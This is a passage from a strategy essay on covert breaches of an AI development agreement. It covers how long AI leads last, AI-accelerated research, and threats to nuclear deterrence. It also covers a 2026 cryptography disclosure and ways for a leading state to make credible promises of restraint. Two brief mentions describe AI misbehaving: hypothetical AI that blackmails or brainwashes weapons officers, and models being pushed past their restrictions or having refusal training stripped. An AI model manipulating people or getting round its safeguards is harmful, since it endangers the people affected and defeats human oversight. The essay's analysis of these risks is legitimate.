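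The violator cannot forget a method, but it can disclose the method to the injured state. Disclosure is easier to check than deletion because the injured state can try the method and see whether it produces a model as good as the violator's. The violator might still hold back a later refinement, and its engineers will know many things that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed. Although a government cannot hand over its engineers, it can assign them to other work and allow inspectors to question them.

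The program may also have produced things that no longer depend on the model. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder into a computer system, and it is most useful to an attacker while the defenders are unaware of it. If the violator discloses one, the injured state can repair it, which removes the violator's gain. The injured state can test each disclosed flaw but cannot know which others were withheld, and repairs to old systems in power stations or weapons may take longer than r. Disclosure helps less with a weapon design. The violator can dismantle any weapons it has built, but it keeps the design. If it shares the design, the two states are equal, but each may be more tempted to strike first.

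The second premise as originally stated is therefore too weak to support the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if the violator cannot return its gain and is also unable or unwilling to share it on terms that the injured state can check. A violator would rather share its model than be bombed, but it might refuse if it thinks the injured state is bluffing.

### Whether a head start lasts

If the violator neither returns nor shares its gain, the injured state has to catch up on its own, and m depends on how fast each side improves after discovery. Suppose each state's AI capability is a single number, roughly its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. At discovery, the violator has 4 units and the injured state has 1. The doubling times below are again assumed.

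| Case | Violator doubles every | Injured state doubles every | Violator after 12 months | Injured state after 12 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth | 6 months | 6 months | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| AI speeds up the violator's research | 4 months | 6 months | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| The injured state copies cheaply | 6 months | 3 months | 16 | 16 | 1 |

When both states grow at the same exponential rate, the head start persists. After t months the violator has 4 × 2^(t/6) units and the injured state has 2^(t/6), so the ratio is always 4. The injured state reaches each level from 4 units up a year after the violator did.

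Whether a permanent one-year lag is a disaster depends on how AI capability translates into power. If power comes from crossing a threshold, such as being able to find a particular kind of flaw in air defense software, the violator's advantage ends when the injured state crosses it a year later. If power depends on the ratio of the two states' capabilities, as it might when one state's AI attacks networks that the other's AI defends, the violator keeps its advantage permanently.

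The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months means a ratio of 2^(L/d). A six-month lead is a factor of 2 when capability doubles every six months, but a factor of 8 when it doubles every two months.

### Evidence that AI leads shrink

The best objection to the first premise is that developers have so far had great difficulty staying ahead of each other. The most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the leading models of any kind. Scher and colleagues estimated in the same year that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

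The evidence from 2026 is a little less one-sided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that, as of March, the top models were converging in the Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on competing answers. Four American companies were within 25 points of each other, led by Anthropic at 1,503, and the best Chinese company, Alibaba, had 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 54-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 percent of the time. But the gap between open-weight and closed models, which had briefly closed in 2024, reopened in 2025, and late in 2026 the best open-weight models still trail by some months. Votes on chat answers are also a poor guide to who would win a conflict.

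Falling costs support the same conclusion. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of achieving a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Costs fall fastest for new capabilities, by about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which usually doesn't take long.

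This supports decay less than it seems to. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, but an injured state that has no comparable model must first train one. Cheaper computation also benefits the leader, as Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* when explaining why open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. If costs fall 13-fold for both states, the ratio between them does not change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year while the price of any fixed level of performance was falling, so keeping up with the newest models is expensive even though imitating last year's best is cheap.

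Secrecy weakens the objection further. Companies catch up quickly in an open market because their rivals publish papers, sell access to their models and lose employees to each other. A violator does none of this willingly, and an injured state that kept the agreement has stopped its own forbidden research. It might learn a lot from spies and defectors, and knowing that something is possible saves researchers time. Even so, a six-month lag between competing companies is weak evidence of how long a state would need to reproduce a program it has just discovered.

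### Research that speeds itself up

The opposite worry is that AI is beginning to do AI research, so whoever has the better model improves faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much the company's AI agents contribute to its research. In October the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success varied widely by task, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed 75 percent of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users. In a September post, OpenAI had cautioned that overall progress probably lags behind such figures because research has many bottlenecks, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

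The most thorough outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

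The lower figure matters to the question of leads because a speed-up that every developer shares does not widen the ratio between them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into late 2026, proposes an explanation in which that ratio would eventually narrow. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from the same technique a year later. If so, Anthropic's doubling would be an example of a leader's method reaching a follower, and would show little about AI improving itself.

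Data from OpenAI suggest a more dramatic acceleration. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. But pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The recent acceleration also does not appear in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår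 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The article reports METR's guess that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The break also has a more mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed its problems, so two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. This would be worrying in a different way, because a state that spent years under an agreement might also accumulate unused ideas and computing power, and OpenAI moved very fast once it could combine the two.

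A lead will not keep widening if AI only makes researchers somewhat faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) identifies the crucial question as whether better AI produces enough additional research to make the next improvement come sooner, even with fixed computing power. He regards METR's findings as moderate evidence that it does. If he is right, a violator could keep extending its lead without acquiring more chips. If each improvement instead requires more computation than the last, growth slows to the rate at which the violator can add chips, and the need for secrecy limits that rate.

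Secrecy may also limit how much a violator can use AI for research. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A hundred researchers using that much every day would use about $840 million worth a year, on top of the cost of training. A covert program would have to hide the chips for both research and training.

### A lead that does not last

If the objection is right and the violator's lead soon disappears, the injured state might wait it out. But the violator might use its advantage before losing it, and the earlier model of preventive war shows when it would. In an example with the same numbers, war reduces each state's payoff by 1, and the injured state has an even chance of winning now, a 20 percent chance in the next period, and an even chance in every period after that.

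In its one strong period, the violator can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from fighting. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most that period's entire yield of 1, and then 6 from the next period on, because the injured state will again be able to secure 4 by force. Discounted, this comes to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the violator attacks. The injured state can expect only 1 from that war, so peace today is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to it, while fighting today is worth 4. It therefore attacks first, even though both states know that the violator's lead would last only one period.

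If the shift Δ is no more than 0.24, the injured state can do better by waiting than by fighting. The violator has nothing to gain by attacking during its strong period, and the injured state can receive nothing in that period and still expect to recover. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 today, compared with an expected 4 from war. When the shift was permanent, the injured state did better by fighting once Δ exceeded about 0.067, so a quick recovery makes it much more willing to wait. But if the lead lasts for two periods, the threshold falls back to 0.067.

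## Whether an AI lead changes the balance between nuclear powers

A violator's lead in AI gives the injured state a reason to fight only if it changes what each side could expect to win in a war. The third premise is that this change, Δ, is large compared with the cost of war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the cost of a war between them could far exceed the value of whatever they were fighting over. Nuclear weapons may also keep Δ small, because a state with much worse AI could still destroy its rival's cities.

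### How AI might overturn the nuclear balance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage that advanced AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the worst actions. A state with a "strategic monopoly," which alone amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, could disregard those weapons as well and decide its rivals' fate.

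A state could gain such a monopoly by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Nuclear powers guard against this by keeping some weapons on submarines and others on mobile trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find both, and that it might find the submarines by making the ocean "transparent" to sensors. AI might also help design a missile defense that could stop whatever the rival launched. A cyberweapon could wreck a rival's power grid and other vital systems at once, although this alone would leave its missiles working. Economic growth is the slowest route. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a state with more AI chips has in effect a larger workforce, and it could eventually outproduce its rivals in weapons and everything else.

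In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best computer programmers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Mitre drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, which lists the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons" separately from a "systemic shift" in the balance of global power. The distinction matters for preventive war because a sudden change in power leaves less time to bargain. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, long-run economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

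### Why a nuclear force is hard to cancel

Fearon, whose theory explains how an expected power shift can cause a war, argues that AI would not produce such a shift between nuclear powers. His essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," appears in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He means the argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence.

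Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, the violator would have to destroy almost all of the injured state's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop almost all of them before they reached their targets.

A disarming strike would have to hit several submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden stores of bombs at about the same time. Suppose the injured state has 100 launchers and the violator has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the violator's chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten that the injured state can retaliate.

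The violator would also have trouble learning which of these figures was right. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse such a strike, which depends on thousands of pieces of equipment and thousands of human or automated steps. To be 95 percent confident that each shot succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row. AI could run better simulations, but the designers of those simulations would still have to guess how untested systems would perform together against an enemy trying to defeat them.

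Fearon draws here on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist's book on whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. Geist concentrates on sensor fusion, which combines reports from satellites, radars and other instruments into a single picture. The attacker has to work out which reports refer to the same object. If two sensors each report 20 objects, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to pair the reports. A good algorithm can match reports from two sensors without trying every pairing, but with three or more sensors the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is always fast. According to Fearon, Geist concludes that AI could not solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a successful first strike, however good the computer.

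The defender can make its launchers harder to destroy by adding decoys. If 100 launchers are hidden among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker must either destroy all 1,000 objects or identify the real launchers almost without error.

Technical progress could undermine Geist's claim more easily than Fearon's point about testing. A problem that is intractable in general may be easy in a particular case, especially if the attacker has much better sensors or a spy has attached tracking devices to the trucks. But even an attacker who seemed to have a solution could not test it without starting the war.

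Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even less likely than a perfect first strike. The other side can build missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, and program them before launch so that nobody can take over their guidance by radio. It can also deliver bombs without missiles. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon sees no reason why a determined state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices. In 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could station them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

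A state that disabled a rival's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack would usually still need to find the launchers. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary in most cases, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government before the other side recovered. The rival can also make such an attack harder by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now, and by protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

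Fearon admits that he has no answer to some imaginable AI powers. For example, disconnecting the computers would not help if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. He objects to arguments that allow AI any ability that the laws of physics do not forbid. If governments took that premise seriously, he thinks, they would have to destroy all such research everywhere rather than race to get these powers first, because they could not trust even their own leaders with them.

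If the injured state discovered the violation late, it might not have time for all of these countermeasures. Putting weapons on the seabed or building hundreds of good decoys could take years. The violator would also need time. Even if its AI designed an excellent submarine detector in an afternoon, factories would have to build the detectors, ships would have to deploy them, and crews would have to learn to use them. The injured state might see some of this happening.

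The argument's first premise therefore leaves out an option for nuclear powers. The injured state need not match the violator's AI if it can protect enough of its weapons by other means, most of which require no advanced AI. Some of these means would be dangerous. For example, making missiles impossible to redirect after launch would protect them from hackers but also prevent their owner from recalling them.

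### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic strength can do little against a nuclear force. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has failed to make the country give up its weapons program. By the same reasoning, even enormous growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

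North Korea is a slightly imperfect example because, as Fearon notes, it can also hit Seoul with conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons are not its only protection. A violator that grew rich could also use its wealth to attract its rival's allies and set the terms of trade. These would be losses for the injured state even if nobody threatened its territory.

Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a conflict between major powers even if it cared less about the outcome. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, so the side that cares more about the issue may prevail even if it is weaker.

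Suppose each state would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the violator would lose 10 by giving way in a dispute, it should accept at most a 10 percent risk of nuclear war to get its way. If the injured state would lose 30 by giving way, it should accept up to 30 percent, so it can prevail by running a risk the violator should not accept. Better drones do not change these limits. A missile defense that halved the violator's losses in a nuclear war would raise its limit to 20 percent. That is still too low to win this dispute, but it would be enough to win one that mattered about equally to both sides.

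### The cost of nuclear war in the model

The earlier model of preventive war supports Fearon's conclusion even if he has underestimated Δ. With the same numbers (δ = 0.9 and an even chance of winning), fighting now is worth 5 − c to the injured state, where c is its loss from the war. The violator can offer it 1 in the current period to keep the peace, so if c is at least 4, fighting is not worthwhile however large the shift.

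A small risk of nuclear war can raise the expected harm that far. If a conventional war does the injured state 1 unit of harm and a nuclear war does it 100, and its attack leads to nuclear war with probability q, the expected harm is 1 + 99q. This reaches 4 when q is about 3 percent. At that risk, the third premise fails for any dispute in which the injured state could lose only what the two sides are disputing.

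The injured state then acquiesces, and its bargaining position may be weaker than it would like. With c above 5, its expected payoff from fighting is negative even before the power shift, so in this model the violator could demand everything at once. But the violator would face similar costs if it tried to take anything by force, so the auction describes their later disputes better than a model in which one side makes all the offers.

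### When peace looks worse than the risk of nuclear war

So far the worst possible peace has had a value of zero, because the violator takes everything in dispute. But an injured state could also lose its independence and its citizens' lives, which were presumably never part of the bargain. Patell and Guest call the use of a decisive advantage against a country's survival "trampling." They think governments that feared it might consider nuclear war a risk worth taking.

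Let x be the chance, as the injured state sees it, that the violator will destroy it in the next period if it acquiesces. Suppose that destruction would cost it 100, as much as a nuclear war. Discounted by 0.9, the danger reduces the value of peace from 1 to 1 − 90x. Fighting is worth 5 − (1 + 99q), or 4 − 99q. If an attack would end the danger whatever its outcome, the injured state does better to attack when

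90x > 99q − 3.

The left side falls to 45x if the injured state ends the danger only by winning, and faces the same chance of destruction as before if it loses. The table gives the value of x above which attacking looks better.

| Chance that an attack leads to nuclear war (q) | Expected cost of war (c) | Threshold for x if any attack ends the danger | Threshold for x if only victory ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
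| 5% | 6.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 8% | 15% |
| 30% | 30.7 | 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 52% | None, even at certainty |

The injured state is now weighing the risk of being destroyed in a war against the risk of being destroyed if it acquiesces, so the value of the original dispute hardly matters. To take hypothetical numbers, a government that sees a 10 percent risk of nuclear war in attacking might still attack if it thought acquiescence carried a 20 percent risk of destruction. A state may accept a risk of war to ensure its survival that it would not accept over a trade dispute or an island.

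If Fearon is right, x should be very low. An injured state whose weapons would survive a first strike can retaliate against any attempt to destroy it, and the violator knows this. Fearon's claim about Δ and the fear of destruction therefore both depend largely on whether the injured state's nuclear force would survive. But that state's leaders can only estimate this when they decide whether to attack.

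### What leaders believe

In another essay in the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues more generally that deterrence depends less on the real speed and consequences of AI progress than on what leaders believe and expect about them. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, a government that disagreed with him might still start a war. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

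A disarming strike cannot be tested beforehand. That uncertainty should discourage the violator from striking, but it also prevents the injured state from ruling out a successful strike. Nobody has data that could settle whether the chance of destruction is 1 percent or 10 percent. In the table's second row, if any attack would end the danger, that difference determines whether the result is peace or war.

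Secret cheating probably raises the injured state's estimate of how much the violator's AI lead changes the nuclear balance. The injured state has learned that its intelligence services missed a large program, so it has less reason to trust them when they report that the program has not produced a way to find submarines. It may also infer that the violator would not have risked breaking the agreement for a minor gain. That inference could be wrong, since the violator may have believed exaggerated claims about AI.

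Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. But he doubts the US government could control the message, because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever develops AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose reducing the danger by making the AI industry more resilient.

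Mueller does not conclude that leaders who fear AI will usually attack, since most avoid large risks they can see, and the costs of a war between great powers are obvious. He adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. Japan's leaders are his example of the opposite attitude, because they started a disastrous war in 1941 when their alternatives looked so bad. A covert AI program could lead the state that was cheated to see acquiescence the same way if the program seemed about to destroy its deterrent.

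### Partial and temporary advantages

Many AI gains would fall well short of a decisive advantage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection edited at RAND, expect that technological leads will be brief and that those who hold them will be unsure how large the leads are or how long they will last. They think this uncertainty would make dramatic moves less attractive. But they also assume that companies will develop AI more or less in the open, so that governments can see breakthroughs coming, and a covert program would violate that assumption.

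A better first strike could be dangerous even if it couldn't disarm the other side. Suppose the violator expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first and 50 if it strikes first itself. In a crisis, it expects to lose less by striking first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50 percent. If AI improves its first strike enough to cut the 50 to 10, that threshold falls to 10 percent. The injured state knows this, so it has more reason to expect an attack and may be quicker to launch its own.

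Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned attack in a period of calm. Such a war would be preemptive, but the risk of it also affects the decision about preventive war, because a government that expects such crises after the power shift has another reason to think that peace will be dangerous. The remedy is to make the injured state's nuclear force harder to destroy, which would push the threshold back up.

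An AI lead would help the violator more in a conventional war. Fearon accepts that whoever first uses AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival does not consider vital, as Azerbaijan did with the help of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He says better targeting would help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that a state able to cripple its rival's military networks while protecting its own might briefly have a great advantage. But he expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground. If both sides had penetrated each other's networks, neither could be sure that a complex operation would work, which might make both more cautious.

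An advantage that lasts only a few weeks could matter if the violator used it to seize an island. Once the violator's troops were ashore, the injured state would have to accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. Δ could therefore be large in a dispute over that island and close to zero in a war for national survival. But a preventive war to protect the island might do the injured state far more harm than losing it would, so even this kind of shift favors acquiescence unless the injured state expects the violator to threaten its vital interests next.

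### A secret capability in 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI had given them a capability that outsiders knew nothing about. They said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

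The December case supports part of the argument that a covert program could be dangerous. A laboratory can find a mathematical weakness without building a factory or test site that a satellite could photograph. A violator could keep such a discovery secret and look for ways to read its rival's messages. It might also gain information that would help it find launchers, but it would still be several steps from destroying them.

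The case also shows that a defense can exist before a weakness is discovered. The newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Governments are slower. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) has since urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. New encryption cannot protect those messages, so a violator that disclosed a weakness of this kind would give up only part of its gain.

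No public evidence shows that AI can now read the world's secrets. The US cybersecurity agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA judged that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. In a statement two days later, the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were real but did not indicate how much an attack would cost or whether anyone could carry it out. An attack on internet cryptography also would not disarm a nuclear power, because its submarines would remain hidden and a properly used table of random codes does not depend on the mathematics such an attack would exploit.

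It is unclear from this case how long such a lead would last. Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries separately in recent months, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. Both companies also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But both are American and told the same government, so their findings do not show that China has caught up.

The secrecy also left outsiders guessing how serious the problem was. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) criticizes the US government for refusing to name the affected algorithms while the experts who could explain them stayed quiet. It also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had halted some of the laboratories' cryptographic research. A foreign government reading these announcements would have to judge which of its own systems might be exposed and whether American intelligence had used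 the weaknesses before anyone disclosed them.

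## Whether the violator can promise not to use its advantage

A promise is credible if others expect its maker to keep it, usually because the maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The violator would have to keep its promise after it had grown stronger and had less to fear from breaking it, and the injured state has just caught it breaking the agreement. According to the fourth premise, nothing the violator does can make its promise credible despite these two problems.

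A violator that already knows it is ahead has less reason to bind itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a binding deal that the United States and China might make before either knows who will win a race to superintelligence. The winner would have to respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each could gain from such a deal, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. A covert program lets the violator learn that it is ahead while the injured state still thinks nobody is racing. After discovery, the violator's main reason to bargain is that the injured state can still attack.

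### A promise that has to survive success

Patell and Guest ask how a United States that openly leads in AI could convince its rivals that it would not trample them, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They call this policy "restraint." Restraint falls short of what the fourth premise requires, since a state could let its rival survive and still impose harsh terms in every other dispute. But a nuclear-armed injured state has little reason to risk nuclear war over ordinary disputes, so a believable promise not to destroy it might be enough to prevent an attack.

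One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state's good behavior while rivals can punish it is weak evidence of how it would act if they could not. Penalties also deter less as a state grows richer. A $100 billion fine would hurt any government now, but might matter little to one whose economy AI had made ten times larger.

The type shift problem is that a state can sincerely promise restraint and still break the promise later. Models of signaling usually give each state a fixed "type," here either restrained or aggressive, which the state knows and its rival does not. But real governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when dominance comes within reach.

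An appendix to their paper derives a threshold for this danger. Let c be the threatened state's loss from a preventive war, V its loss if the stronger state tramples it, and p the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If the threatened state waits, its expected loss is pV, so attacking is better for it if p exceeds c/V. This holds even if it is certain that the present government means well. If the threatened state would lose 100 by being trampled and 10 by going to war, it can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of such a change.

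### Four ways to pay for credibility

Any state can make a promise, so one that wants to be believed usually has to put something at stake. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies these losses by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does the final cost depend on its conduct? | What a violator might do |
|---|---|---|---|
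| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Make a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Pay a large fine |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Fund inspectors for 30 years |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Leave assets with a third party |

Quek focused mainly on threats. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays for them immediately but recoups some of the cost if it fights, because the shelters reduce the harm to its people. Patell and Guest adapt the scheme to promises of restraint.

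Tying hands works only if breaking the promise would hurt the violator more than it helps. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation. But voters may not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign rival, particularly if the country benefits, and a state with a decisive advantage could ignore foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a government might rather grow rich in a friendly world than rule a hostile one, but they doubt it would be enough.

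A sunk cost can reveal good intentions only if a restrained violator is more willing to bear it than an aggressive one. Suppose the violator would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive violator and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained violator would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because peace would also let it dominate. The aggressive violator would make any sacrifice the restrained one would, so the injured state can't learn from the sacrifice which kind it faces.

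Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek points out that they can also be promises themselves, because a state that has committed to future payments may stop making them. A violator that agreed to fund inspectors for 30 years could send them home once nobody was able to stop it.

Reducible costs are more promising because the violator has already given up control of the assets, so the penalty does not depend on angry voters or foreign opinion. But the violator must risk losing at least as much as it could gain from dominance, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

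Even with a large enough penalty, the injured state could not tell what kind of government it was dealing with. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive state makes the same promise as a restrained one because it would rather promise than be attacked. The injured state is then safe only while the penalty remains in place. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive state is so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than gain dominance and leave it unused. If the penalty were large enough, such a state would refuse to promise, which would reveal its intentions.

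Real people may be easier to persuade than the players in these models. In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge one fictional country's threat to fight another over territory. The threatening country used one of the four kinds of signal and bore a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. All four kinds, including sunk costs, made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did at a cost of 2.

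Those respondents knew of no earlier deception. *The Price of Peace* (2019) argues that how persuasive a costly signal is depends partly on who receives it, because people tend to accept information that fits their existing beliefs. A government that has just uncovered a secret program may see even a costly concession as a trick to gain time.

### Making the promise impossible to break

A state could also try to make itself unable to trample a rival, instead of ensuring that it would suffer for doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing superweapons, or AI that refuses to use them against another country even if its own government asks.

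Nobody knows how to reliably limit a model to peaceful uses. Users still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse. Even a model that did only peaceful research might make discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons. Models also help develop their successors, so any guarantee would have to hold for each new generation. Patell and Guest warn that fixing a model's goals so firmly would be dangerous in itself, because developers might later need to correct them. A rival would also have to verify that the AI it knew about was harmless and that the violator had no other powerful AI.

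Patell and Guest also discuss devices that are more speculative, including escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the state forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, the state can wait until then to break its promise. To avoid this problem, the state could use computing power as the escrow, keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state attacked its rival. A state with a decisive advantage might try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

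In the model's earlier example where the violator's chance of winning rose from 50 to 80 percent for one period, the violator could get 7 by attacking in that period and at most 6.4 by keeping the peace. It would therefore do better to keep the peace if attacking meant forfeiting a deposit worth more than 0.6. Peace would then be worth up to 4.24 to the injured state, compared with 4 from fighting immediately, so neither state would need to attack.

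If the lead is permanent, the deposit would have to be almost four times as large as for the temporary lead, and the third party would have to keep it indefinitely. To make peace worth 4 to the injured state today, the violator would have to give it everything in the present period and promise it 3.33 after the shift. Without the deposit, the violator could later reduce the 3.33 to 1 and gain 2.33.

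An active shield is a weapon that its owner can use only for defense. A fairly simple version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would be harder to build, because it would have to detect the attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to fool it. The rival would also have to be sure that the owner was not building ordinary weapons.

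With automatic degradation, a state that attacked would lose some of its own assets without anyone having to decide to punish it. For example, a kill switch might cut off power to the state's military data centers if sensors detected a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the UN sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a significant violation, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A fully automatic system would be harder to obstruct, but a false alarm could cripple an innocent state, and an enemy might try to cause one.

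### When the state making the promise has already cheated

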